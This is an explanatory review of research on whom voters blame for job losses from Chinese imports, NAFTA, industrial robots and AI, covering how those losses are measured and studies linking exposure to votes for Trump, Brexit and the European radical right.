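# Whom Voters Blame for Technology-Driven Job Loss and What It Means for AI Governance

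## What is misplaced blame, and how is it measured?

New machines and foreign competition have put people out of work since the first power looms. Those who lose their jobs, and the many more who see it happen, form a view of who or what was responsible. That view can affect what they want from a government, such as a tariff, a tax on robots, a retraining scheme or a closed border. Over the past fifteen years or so, economists have estimated what actually destroyed the jobs while political scientists have studied whom people blame, and the two answers often differ.

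In late 2018, General Motors (GM) announced that it would stop production at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, eliminating some 1,600 jobs. An assembler there might blame the robots that weld car bodies, the firms that make the robots, or GM, whose managers chose which plants to close. Others might blame a government that signed a trade agreement or failed to keep a promise, Mexican or Chinese workers who do similar work for less, or immigrants. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) studied coverage of the GM closures in the United States and Canada. They found that financial and industry outlets focused on the company's savings and on government policy, while more political outlets focused on President Trump's promises to save such jobs. Canadian papers also reported anger at the Conservatives, for decisions they made in the 2008 bailout, and at the Liberals, who were in office when GM announced the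 closures. Another cause was a change in demand that was no one's fault. Lordstown built a compact sedan at a time when American buyers were turning to bigger vehicles.

Displacement here means losing a job, or most of its tasks, to a machine, software or competing workers elsewhere. Blame for displacement is misplaced when it is out of proportion to how much the blamed person or thing contributed to the loss. A voter who blames imports for part of a loss is therefore not mistaken if imports caused part of it.

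People can misplace blame for job losses in two ways. The older and better-studied error is blaming foreigners for losses caused by automation. The newer one is over-attribution to AI, in which people blame AI for losses that mostly had other causes, such as a recession, high interest rates or a firm that hired too many people in a boom.

Blame, unlike a causal share, also involves a moral judgment. A worker may fairly resent an employer who gave two weeks' notice, or a legislature that let unemployment benefits lapse, though neither caused the job loss. The definition covers only mistakes about what caused the job losses, because evidence can identify those, at least in principle.

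Judging whether blame is misplaced requires a causal benchmark, an estimate of how many jobs would have survived if imports, robots, or AI had stayed at their earlier levels. Without one, a claim that blame is misplaced only sets one person's hunch about the economy against another's. Economists have built such benchmarks for imports and robots, and most use the same method.

### The shift-share measure

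Nobody can rerun the 2000s without China, so economists compare places that the same national change hit harder or more lightly. Some American regions made furniture and some made aircraft. When Chinese furniture arrived, the furniture regions took most of the blow. A shift-share measure turns this into a number by combining a region's industry mix (the share) with the national change in each industry (the shift):

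exposure of region *r* = sum over industries *i* of (share of *r*'s workers in *i*) × (national change per worker in *i*)

Suppose 20% of a region's workers make furniture and 5% make cars. Nationally, imports rise by $5,000 per worker in furniture and $1,000 per worker in cars, and imports don't change in other industries. The region's exposure is 0.20 × $5,000 plus 0.05 × $1,000, or $1,050 per worker. A neighboring region with 1% of its workers in furniture and 20% in cars has an exposure of $250 per worker. Researchers calculate every region's exposure, then estimate how much more employment fell in regions with higher exposure.

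The version for robots also corrects for industry growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties that roughly form one labor market, and tracked robots in 19 industries. A growing industry buys more of everything, including robots, and those purchases displace nobody. So for each industry they took the rise in robots per worker and subtracted the robots the industry would have added by expanding at its old robot density. The correction made little difference because industries had few robots at the start of the period.

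A more serious problem is that an industry's imports or robot use may rise because of trouble at home. If American furniture makers were failing for other reasons and imports filled the gap, anyone making a naive comparison would blame China for losses that had already happened. Similarly, the score would reflect something other than the technology if carmakers bought robots because a union had pushed up wages, or if a recession in Detroit changed both employment and robot purchases.

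Researchers deal with this by using other countries' figures as an instrument, a variable that moves with the suspected cause but should have no other connection to the outcome. Acemoglu and Restrepo built a second exposure score from the average robot adoption of Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics. They then kept only the part of American exposure that this European score could predict. If Swedish and American factories in the same industry both start buying robots, the most likely reason is that the robots got better, since a wage dispute in Detroit would not lead Swedish factories to buy them. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might be a poor guide to the American one. Studies of the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports into rich countries from the 1990s to about 2010, use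 China's exports to other rich countries in the same way.

The instrument fails if something else hit the same industries in every rich country at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged this and checked for it. They found that the zones with high robot exposure had shown no unusual trend in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990, before the robots were installed, and that their estimates held up when they controlled for Chinese imports, offshoring and other kinds of equipment. This is decent evidence, though such tests can't rule out every other cause.

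The limits of exposure scores also affect research on voting, much of which uses them. A county's score does not show that anyone there lost a job, and it is the same for a cabinetmaker as for a school nurse. Scores also support comparisons only between places, so if robots eliminated the same number of jobs in every region, a comparison of regions would find no effect. Finally, scores do not measure what voters believe. If exposed regions vote differently, their voters may be blaming foreigners, the government, or nobody in particular, and researchers can find out which only by asking them.

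### How many jobs went to imports and to robots

China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated how many jobs were lost because of the growth after 1999. Three of them, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, had developed the regional method a few years earlier.

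They began with the industries that competed directly with Chinese goods. Manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, and they estimated that 560,000 of those jobs, about 10% of the decline, would have survived if Chinese imports had stopped gaining market share. They then added losses among suppliers. Iron mines, for example, sell most of their ore to manufacturers, chiefly steel mills, so when the mills lose customers, the mines lose orders. Including these supply links raised the estimated loss to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate estimate, based on commuting zones, was 2.4 million. It included local effects, such as shops losing customers when a factory closes. They found no reliable evidence that industries not exposed to Chinese competition were hiring the people who had lost their jobs.

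Each method misses something the other captures, so the published result is a range of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs. The researchers considered the lower figure conservative.

The published numbers for robots are smaller. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or 120,000 robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, or about six jobs per robot. Multiplying this local estimate by all the new robots gives about 756,000 jobs, but that is not a valid national total, because robots in one zone also make goods cheaper in the others and add to capital income across the country. After allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, which is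 3.3 per robot. This estimate depends on a model and on assumed values, such as a cost saving of about 30% from robots, and they advised more caution about the national figure than about the local one.

People still cite older estimates from the working paper of the same title (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), which gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Its summary also gave a figure of 5.6 workers per robot. That figure describes a local labor market, so people who quote it as a national one overstate the loss, even by Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimates.

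The estimates of 400,000 jobs lost to robots and 2.0 to 2.4 million lost to Chinese imports don't show that imports did five or six times the damage. They cover different periods, and the robot figure allows for gains spread across the country that the import figures mostly leave out. Acemoglu and Restrepo give a fairer comparison in a footnote, using similar local measures for both. Chinese imports lowered the employment share by about one percentage point, about 2.5 times the effect of robots.

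Robots are also only one narrow category of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo defined a robot as a machine that is reprogrammable, multipurpose and able to run without a human operator, which excludes textile looms, cranes and conveyor belts. Losses to those machines would not appear in the 400,000 total, so it does not measure the effect of all machines. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for similar harm from information technology and from capital equipment in general and found none, so it would be wrong to assume that the uncounted losses are large.

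In the robot model, about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labor in an exposed zone came from local services and construction, where people lost work because factory families had less to spend. About half of the import losses in the supply-chain estimate also fell outside manufacturing. A waitress in a car town may lose her job because of a welding robot she has never seen, and she can hardly be expected to know that automation is to blame.

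### The 88 percent claim

Many people who followed this debate in the press will have seen a different and much more lopsided benchmark. *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj 2015), a short report from Ball State University, attributes almost 88% of recent manufacturing job losses to productivity growth and 13.4% to trade. (The shares add to more than 100% because growing demand at home offset 1.2% of the losses.) If that is right, voters who blamed foreign competition for the collapse of factory work were wrong by a wide margin. Hicks drew roughly that conclusion in a column for Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research, where he listed huge job losses to trade among the "big" myths about manufacturing.

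The method is an accounting exercise in which employment depends on domestic purchases, exports, imports and output per worker. Hicks and Devaraj calculated that making what American factories produced in 2010 would have required 20.3 million workers at the productivity of 2000. Factories actually employed 12.1 million, so productivity accounts for 8.2 million jobs "not filled", well above the 5.6 million that manufacturing lost in the decade. They warned that these were not literally jobs lost to productivity, though this warning spread less widely than the percentage. Without the productivity gains, they explained, prices would have been higher and customers would have bought less.

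Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, criticized the calculation in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). She began with computers. Government statisticians adjust prices for quality, so if buyers will pay 15% more for this year's faster model, 100 of the new machines count as 115 of the old. This is correct practice, but over decades of faster chips it greatly increased measured output. From 1977 to 2016, measured output rose by 19,257% in the computer and electronics industry and by 45% in the rest of manufacturing. The computer and electronics industry produced about 13% of manufacturing's value added but accounted for most of the apparent growth.

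Of Hicks and Devaraj's 8.2 million unfilled jobs, 3.9 million, or nearly half, are in the computer industry, which actually lost about 694,000 jobs. Houseman called the claim absurd. A computer made in 2010 is better than one made in 2000, but that does not mean machines replaced the people who built computers.

Houseman then repeated the calculation for 1977 to 2016, when manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private-sector employment as a whole. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85% of that gap when the computer industry is included but 39% when it is excluded, with slower output growth accounting for the other 61%. These percentages describe a relative decline over four decades, so the 39% is not a correction of the 88% for 2000 to 2010. They do show how much such an estimate can depend on the treatment of a single industry.

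Even if the output figures were perfect, a rise in productivity would not necessarily come from automation. Productivity is output divided by labor, and many other things can raise it. Houseman cited a study of wooden furniture, an industry that Chinese imports hit very hard. Two very large plants had survived. One had mechanized its finishing and made furniture for customers to assemble at home, which shifted labor to the buyer. The other was importing all its wooden furniture from China. Changes like these raise measured output per worker, so they appear as productivity growth even though they were in good part a response to trade.

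The timing also doesn't fit the productivity explanation. Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post that borrows the report's title, points out that productivity grew at least as fast before 2000. The same exercise run from 1987 to 2000 would imply that factory employment would have risen by 60% without productivity growth. Yet factory employment was roughly stable in the 1990s, then fell by a fifth between 2000 and 2007. Productivity growth is unlikely to have caused this sudden drop, since it was already under way before 2000 and, if anything, slowed afterward.

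The two sides give fairly similar estimates of the factory jobs lost to trade. Hicks and Devaraj attributed about 750,000 lost jobs to trade with all countries, and Acemoglu and colleagues attributed 560,000 to the direct effect of China alone. Hicks and Devaraj noted the resemblance themselves. They disagree with Houseman about the large remainder, which they attribute to productivity and many readers take to mean robots. Houseman replies that nobody has shown this, and that some of what they count as productivity is an effect of trade. Her review of the causal studies found that trade was a major factor in the collapse of the 2000s and that there was little support for automation as its cause. She still gives automation a role. In a shorter statement, *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?*, she held globalization "coupled with automation" responsible for the large losses since the 1990s.

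Her case is stronger because the accounting could not identify causes, as its authors partly conceded, and the studies that can identify them point mostly to trade for those years.

### Were voters wrong?

The evidence that technology did more damage than trade is shaky for American factories after 2000, though political scientists who write about the scapegoating of foreigners often treat it as settled. A voter in 2016 who gave Chinese imports as one reason for factory closures had picked the best-documented single cause. Blaming China for nearly all of the decline in manufacturing jobs was an overstatement, since estimates of its share run from a tenth, counting only direct competition, to about a sixth with suppliers included. An earlier study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, covering 1990 to 2007, put the share at a quarter. Economists don't agree on what caused much of the rest. Recession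 accounts for some of it, and other economists have attributed sizable parts to a strong dollar and to multinationals that moved work abroad, but those estimates overlap and can't be added together.

The voter's position is weaker over a longer period. Manufacturing's share of private employment fell from 35% in 1953 to just under 10% in 2016, and most of that decline came before China was a serious competitor. A Detroit autoworker who blames only foreigners is probably missing more of the cause than a cabinetmaker in North Carolina who does the same, because the car industry uses 38% of existing industrial robots, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's count, and Detroit was the commuting zone most exposed to robots in the United States. There is much less evidence for blaming immigrants than for blaming imports. Economists have mostly found that immigration has small effects on the employment of natives,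 though they disagree about this.

Some job losses could not be assigned to a single cause even with perfect estimates. In *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed the evidence on why a smaller share of American adults was employed in 2018 than in 1999. Aging alone would have produced a fall of about the size observed. Within age groups, they ranked Chinese imports and robots as the most important drivers among the causes they could quantify, but they warned that the causes are unlikely to be separable. For example, one study in Houseman's review found that after Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in 2000, some American firms responded to the new competition by investing in labor-saving equipment. A worker replaced by that equipment lost the job to both automation and Chinese competition, and would not be plainly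 wrong to blame either.

The claim that voters blamed foreigners for job losses caused by machines is true of some places and periods, but it is too strong for the 2000s as a whole. The opposite claim, that people blame AI for job losses with other causes, is even harder to test because estimates of the jobs lost to AI are recent and do not yet agree.

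## Did import competition change how people vote?

Trade is a useful baseline because it did cause some of the job losses that voters blamed on it, as when Chinese competition closed a local plant. To find out whether such losses changed elections, researchers have mostly reused the shift-share measure, with votes instead of jobs as the outcome.

### American elections after 2000

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied presidential and congressional elections between 2000 and 2016. It measured each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports and controlled for its dependence on manufacturing, its demographics and its earlier voting.

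Places hit harder by import competition moved toward the Republicans. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote rose by 0.9 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th percentile. From 2000 to 2016, the difference was about one point. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

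The effect on seats in the House of Representatives was much larger. In the same kind of comparison, the chance of electing a Republican rose 11.8 percentage points more in a highly exposed district than in a less exposed one between 2002 and 2010, although the Republican share of the House vote hardly changed. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, and lost votes in safe ones, but their estimates for each type of district are too imprecise to confirm this. The gain in seats appeared only with the 2010 midterm elections, after most of the growth in imports, and lasted through 2016.

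Most of the new winners were conservative Republicans, and most of the losers were moderate Democrats. But the Republican gains came from counties where non-Hispanic whites were a majority. In the remaining counties, exposure helped liberal Democrats, whose chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Donations from the left grew about 35% more in highly exposed districts than in less exposed ones, and donations from the right grew about 23% more, with no clear change among moderate donors. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of false positives, and they call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

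Yi Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained votes in House elections in counties more exposed to Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their results, since they found no Republican gain in House votes either. The evidence for a shift to the right therefore rests on presidential votes and House seats.

### What the estimate means in votes

In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure* (2016), the same four economists estimated how import competition from China affected the 2016 election. They used import penetration, which compares Chinese imports with the size of the American market for the same goods, and averaged it over the jobs in each commuting zone. Each extra percentage point of growth in import penetration added 1.67 points to the Republican share of the two-party vote. In a county with 100,000 two-party votes, that means 1,670 people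 voting Republican instead of Democratic, which moves the margin by 3,340 votes. Import penetration grew by 1.18 points in the average zone between 2000 and 2014.

They then asked what would have happened in close states if Chinese imports had grown more slowly:

| State | Actual result | Import growth 25% smaller | Import growth 50% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 13,107 | Clinton by 29,608 | Clinton by 72,324 |
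| Wisconsin | Trump by 24,081 | Clinton by 8,455 | Clinton by 40,991 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 73,224 | Trump by 21,739 | Clinton by 29,746 |

With import growth halved, Hillary Clinton would have won the electoral college by 278 votes to 260. (The economists worked from an early count, and Trump's final margins in these states were smaller.)

They call this scenario "extremely restrictive". It assumes that weaker import growth would have changed nothing else, including which candidate the Republicans nominated. It also applies a comparison between counties to whole states, which assumes that imports changed no votes in counties that were not exposed to them. The calculation is best read as a guide to the size of the effect, which was large enough to decide a close election.

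### NAFTA and the Democrats

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States and Mexico starting in 1994, produced a bigger shift. In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022) scored counties by how much tariffs had protected their industries in 1990, giving more weight to goods that Mexico was good at exporting. Counties that made textiles, clothing and shoes, many of them in the South, scored highest. By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen by roughly 5 to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter.

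Those counties had been the most Democratic in the country. By the early 2000s, they had moved about 5 points toward the Republicans in presidential elections, relative to the least exposed quarter. A county that split evenly in the early 1990s would have had a Republican lead of more than 10 points. Choi and colleagues found no sign that population fell in the counties that lost jobs, which makes it less likely that the vote shifted because Democrats moved away.

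The county result shrinks when Choi and colleagues allow counties with few college graduates to follow their own political trend, so it might partly reflect the wider drift of less educated voters away from the Democrats. They argue that education in these counties is a proxy for opposition to free trade, and they checked this with a survey that interviewed about 750 people in both 1992 and 1994. People who favored limits on imports in 1992 were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have moved toward the Republicans by 1994. Overall, 26% of respondents moved that way. Controlling for opinions on abortion, health reform and gay people in the military made little difference.

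Among protectionists, the shift away from the Democrats was larger for white voters, especially men and people without a degree, and for those with conservative social views. Choi and colleagues argue that many of these voters had stayed with the Democrats for economic reasons while agreeing with Republicans on social issues, and that NAFTA removed one of their reasons to stay.

This study comes closer than the others to identifying whom voters held responsible. President Bill Clinton pushed NAFTA through Congress against the wishes of much of his own party, and historians cited by Choi and colleagues describe a lasting sense of betrayal. Only 38% of people approved of NAFTA overall, and approval was about 5 points lower in the most exposed states than in the least exposed. Blaming Clinton for some of the job losses would be reasonable, since he signed NAFTA into law.

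Choi and colleagues suspect that publicity also explains why NAFTA changed more votes than Chinese imports did, even though the later opening to China involved more trade. They did not test this, but American network news devoted far more time to trade and jobs in 1992 and 1993 than in the years around China's entry into the World Trade Organization. A debate on NAFTA between Vice President Al Gore and Ross Perot, a billionaire who had run for president against the agreement, set a CNN viewing record that stood for two decades.

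### Brexit and the European radical right

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) compared each British region's vote with its exposure to the growth in Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, using American imports from China as the instrument. Leave's share was 2 percentage points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed than another, roughly the gap between an average region and one in the top sixth. This difference between regions is modest, but Leave would have lost if its national share had been 2 points lower.

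Immigration dominated the campaign, but regions with more immigrants leaned, if anything, toward Remain, perhaps because immigrants tend to settle in younger and more prosperous places such as London. The published version, Colantone and Stanig (2018), adds that support for Leave was higher where more immigrants had come from countries that had recently joined the EU. Immigration from those countries may therefore explain part of the regional pattern, even though immigration as a whole does not.

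In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), the same two researchers looked for a similar pattern in 76 parliamentary elections held in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. China's share of these countries' imports rose from about 1% to 7% over that period. Districts in regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved to the right and gave more votes to nationalist parties and to the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites. Colantone and Stanig describe the effect on the radical right as "non-negligible".

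Germany is an important test because its factories gained customers abroad as well as competitors. Dippel, Gold, Heblich and Pinto, in *The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters* (2022), compared German counties between 1987 and 2009 and separated imports from exports. Imports from low-wage countries raised support for nationalist parties, while growing exports lowered it. Low-skilled manufacturing workers reacted most, and changes in the local labor market accounted for much of the effect. This makes it harder to argue that exposed places were turning nationalist for other reasons, because trade had the opposite effect where it brought work. But the nationalist parties were small and won no seats in the federal parliament in those years, so the added votes gave them little power.

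### How much of the populist vote does this explain?

The political scientist Yotam Margalit thinks readers draw too much from such results. In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), he distinguishes outcome significance, which a factor has if it changes who wins, from explanatory significance, which it has if it accounts for a large part of the vote. In a close election, a factor can easily change who wins while accounting for only a small part of the vote. Margalit argues that this is true of economic shocks and populism, the politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite.

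In Michigan, halving the growth of Chinese imports would have changed the votes of about 43,000 people. Extending the same calculation to no growth gives about 85,000, roughly 13 times as many as needed to reverse the result. Yet Trump received about 2.3 million votes in the state, so import growth would account for less than 4% of them.

Defenders of the economic explanation can reply that this understates the role of economics. Comparisons between regions miss any effect that was the same everywhere, such as that of a national campaign about lost factories that also persuaded people in towns that never had a factory. Chinese imports were also only one of several economic shocks in this period. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that European regions hit harder by the recession after 2008 turned more toward anti-establishment parties. Some seemingly cultural motives may also have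 an economic origin, if people grow more hostile to immigrants when their local economy declines.

These replies are reasonable, but none includes an estimate that would close a gap as large as the one in Michigan. It is safer to conclude, as Margalit does, that import competition probably helped decide some important votes, but that most people who voted for Trump or Brexit would have done so without it.

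### Economic hardship or threatened status

In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Diana Mutz, also a political scientist, used a survey that interviewed the same 1,200 or so Americans in 2012 and 2016. People who lost a job or income between the interviews did not move toward Trump more than others did, which counts against hardship as the explanation. A growing preference for hierarchy among social groups did predict a move toward him, as did a change in people's opinions on trade and China or in how close they thought the candidates were to those opinions. Mutz concluded that members of dominant groups, such as white Americans and men, were reacting to a feeling that their own standing and their country's were under threat.

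The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). He argued that her measures could not separate status from economic interest, and that the repeated interviews were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Mutz published a reply defending her conclusion.

Much of the disagreement depends on why people oppose trade. Mutz treats worry about trade and China largely as a sign of threatened status. In earlier work with Edward Mansfield, she found that Americans' opinions on trade reflect their views of the national economy and of foreigners more than their own finances. Morgan replies that people can have economic reasons to oppose trade. A teacher in a town that has lost its furniture plant may have a secure salary and still have good reason to worry about the value of her house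 or her children's prospects. If she turns against trade, Mutz's test for personal hardship won't detect her economic reasons, and her opinion of China will count as evidence of threatened status.

Morgan's argument is stronger, because a measure that fits both explanations can't show which one is right. But he did not show that Mutz was wrong about status, and her finding about personal hardship still holds. The two explanations may also work together. The NAFTA study found the largest shift among protectionists who were already socially conservative. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019), a later review by Colantone and Stanig, describes economic explanations as partly competing with the cultural ones and partly complementing them.

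### Why surveys of individuals find so little

Mutz's finding is part of a wider puzzle. Studies that compare regions tend to find that trade affects votes, but surveys that compare individuals often find only a weak link between a person's own economic position and their vote.

People vote partly on the state of the economy around them, as well as their own finances, which political scientists call sociotropic voting. Colantone and Stanig used a large survey taken just before the Brexit referendum and found that people in exposed regions were more likely to support Leave. Service workers reacted about as strongly as anyone else, though Chinese goods did not compete with their work. Retired people were the exception. Suppose a mill closes and support for Leave rises by 2 points among everyone in town. A researcher who compares the laid-off millworkers with their neighbors will find no difference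 and may conclude that the closure had no effect. Comparing the town with another that kept its mill would show the 2-point rise.

James Bisbee and Peter Rosendorff argue in *Antiglobalization Sentiment* that exposure to import competition matters most to people who can't easily move to other work. An electrician in a factory that faces foreign competition can use the same skills elsewhere, while a sewing-machine operator may have no other work to move to. A survey that groups both together as exposed will average a strong reaction with a weak one. Comparing regions may partly avoid this problem, because most people have few alternatives where one industry dominates.

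Regional studies can't show who changed their vote. In the districts that Autor and colleagues studied, higher exposure also raised turnout, by 2.6 points between low and high exposure, so some of the shift could come from people who had not voted before.

### What a vote does not reveal about blame

Even a perfect estimate of how many votes import competition changed would not show whom those voters blamed. Colantone and Stanig acknowledge this about Brexit. A vote for Leave could express anger at Prime Minister David Cameron and the political establishment, who mostly supported Remain, or opposition to international integration or to immigration. Their regional results are compatible with each of these explanations.

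In their survey data, people who disliked immigration were much more likely to support Leave, and once Colantone and Stanig accounted for these attitudes, exposure to imports predicted little more. Attitudes toward immigration were more negative in regions that Chinese imports had hit harder, but they had no clear relation to how many immigrants lived there. Colantone and Stanig note that immigration may have served as a scapegoat for economic decline. In their article *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?*, they blamed politicians for encouraging this.

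That suggests misplaced blame, but the survey did not ask respondents whom they held responsible for the factory closures. A person in a declining town might want less immigration because jobs and public services have become scarcer, even if they know that immigrants did not cause the decline.

American votes are no easier to interpret. Exposed white areas turned to conservative Republicans while other exposed areas turned to liberal Democrats, which would be odd if everyone blamed the same culprit. The 2008 presidential results are stranger still, because exposed counties moved toward John McCain, who supported free trade and whose party already held the White House. Their voters were neither punishing the party in power nor choosing protection from imports. A voter there who chose Gore in 2000 and McCain in 2008 may have blamed China, Washington, immigrants or the owners of the plant, or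 may have been thinking about something else.

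## Do workers exposed to robots or AI vote differently?

Voters who lose work to Chinese competition can back a candidate who promises tariffs, but Americans who lost work to robots had no comparable option in 2016, because Donald Trump barely mentioned technology and never offered to restrict it. If exposure to robots changed votes anyway, the politicians who benefited were campaigning on other issues, mostly trade and immigration. That would be consistent with misplaced blame but would not prove it, since people can vote for a candidate without accepting that candidate's explanation of what happened to their jobs.

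### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 (Romney) and 2016 (Trump) with the growth in robot exposure from 2011 to 2015 across 3,108 American counties. They measured exposure using a shift-share measure much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, with 19 industries and 722 commuting zones.

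Counties with more new robots moved further toward Trump. Before controls, the Republican share rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Exposed counties were also less educated and more rural, with higher unemployment, all of which could have helped Trump even without robots. Frey and colleagues controlled for these differences and for manufacturing, offshoring, routine work and Chinese imports. When they also compared only counties within the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

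Their preferred estimate is larger, about 0.9 points. It uses each area's 1980 industry mix as an instrument, on the reasoning that this mix can't reflect local troubles just before the election. But the instrument still relies on American robot purchases, so the estimate could still reflect trouble in an American industry that affected both robot buying and votes.

Frey and colleagues tried a second instrument for that reason, based on robot adoption in ten European countries. With a moderate set of controls, the result is similar to the first instrument's. With the full set, the second instrument predicts American exposure too poorly to give a useful estimate, and the margin of error runs from well below zero to an implausibly large effect. So the evidence that robots themselves changed these votes is weaker than the evidence that they eliminated jobs.

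The size of the effect also needs explaining. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, for an earlier period, that one more robot per thousand workers leaves about 390 fewer people in work in a place of 100,000 people. Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the same increase moves 1.3% of the two-party vote to Trump, or about 650 people if 50,000 vote. Even if everyone who lost work switched, about 260 people who had not lost work would have to switch too. Neighbors and relatives of those who lost work may also have reacted, as people in towns hit by imports seem to have done, or the estimate may include the effect of something besides robots.

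Frey and colleagues then calculated how the closest states would have voted if robot exposure had grown more slowly. The margins are percentages of the vote:

| State | Actual result | Exposure growth 10% smaller | Exposure growth 75% smaller | Exposure growth 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.22 | Clinton by 0.20 | Clinton by 2.92 | Clinton by 3.75 |
| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.76 | Trump by 0.66 | Clinton by 0.05 | Clinton by 0.26 |
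| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.72 | Trump by 0.64 | Trump by 0.15 | Clinton by 0.01 |

In the last column, Clinton wins the electoral college by 278 votes to 260. That win depends on Pennsylvania, where she leads by a hundredth of a percentage point, or roughly 600 votes. Reducing the estimate by less than a tenth would be enough for Trump to keep the state and the presidency, even with no growth in robot exposure. The margin of error is several times larger than that reduction. The Michigan result is much more robust, partly because the state makes cars and partly because Trump won it by fewer than 11,000 votes, so almost anything that helped him there could have been decisive.

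Autor and colleagues reached the same 278 to 260 count by assuming half the growth in Chinese imports. The two calculations are compatible because, in an election this close, several causes can each have been large enough to change the winner. Margalit's warning against reading too much into such results applies to robots as well as imports.

### Robots and the European radical right

A robot can eliminate an assembler's job and raise the pay of the technician who programs it. If both live in the same county, their reactions may cancel out in the county average. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) avoids this problem by scoring the vulnerability of individuals to robots instead of that of places. It covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

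Scoring people's exposure to automation by their current job misses some of the people it has affected, because automation itself changes who holds which job. If a machine operator loses his job to a robot and becomes a waiter, he would be counted as safe because robots rarely do a waiter's work. The method would also miss a young man who would have followed his father into the plant if it had still been hiring.

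Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done in the labor market before robots were introduced, given the person's characteristics and region. They combined these probabilities with a score for how easily machines can do each occupation. If someone had a 40% chance of working on an assembly line that scores 0.8 and a 60% chance of working in a shop that scores 0.3, the expected score would be 0.5. Finally, they factored in the pace of robot adoption in that person's country in a given year, so the same kind of person counts as more exposed where firms were installing robots faster.

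People with higher exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where all three researchers were professors, reports a difference of 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, when average support was about 5%. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* quotes an increase of 2.8 points from the article, on a baseline of 4.8%. Either way, the effect is more than half as large as the radical right's average support. It also varied by place. The most and least exposed people differed by a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and by 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002.

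People exposed to robots were also less likely to have a permanent contract, more pessimistic about the economy, and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. These results make the voting effect more believable, because one would expect robot adoption to lead to protest votes through this kind of insecurity and discontent.

The radical left gained too, but only about a third as much. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the radical right had more to offer workers who had lost out to machines than a socialist party that blamed factory owners, because the radical right combined economic protection with the defense of an older way of life that immigrants, globalization and computers had all supposedly disrupted.

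The study's main weakness is that it predicts people's exposure to robots instead of observing it. A 50-year-old man who left school early may get a high score without ever having encountered a robot, and men like him had other reasons to support the radical right. Anelli and colleagues partly address this by controlling for opposition to immigration, traditional values, a sense of threatened status and exposure to globalization. Exposure to robots still predicted radical-right voting. These controls may even be too strict. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, holding that hostility constant would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

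### Losing status without losing the job

Neither study can distinguish people who lost their jobs from people who kept them and worried. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Kurer could make this distinction because he used surveys that interviewed the same people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over many years. He studied routine workers, such as machine operators and bookkeepers, whose tasks follow fixed procedures that a machine can learn.

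Kurer found that routine workers' support for right-wing populist parties came more from fear of social decline than from actual hardship. An earlier conference version of his work reported that support for conservative and populist right parties faded once people left routine jobs, whether they had moved up or down. For example, a bookkeeper whose firm buys accounting software might keep her job and salary, but the firm doesn't replace colleagues who retire, and it eliminates the office manager post she was counting on. In Kurer's account, she is more likely to turn to the populist right than a colleague who was laid off.

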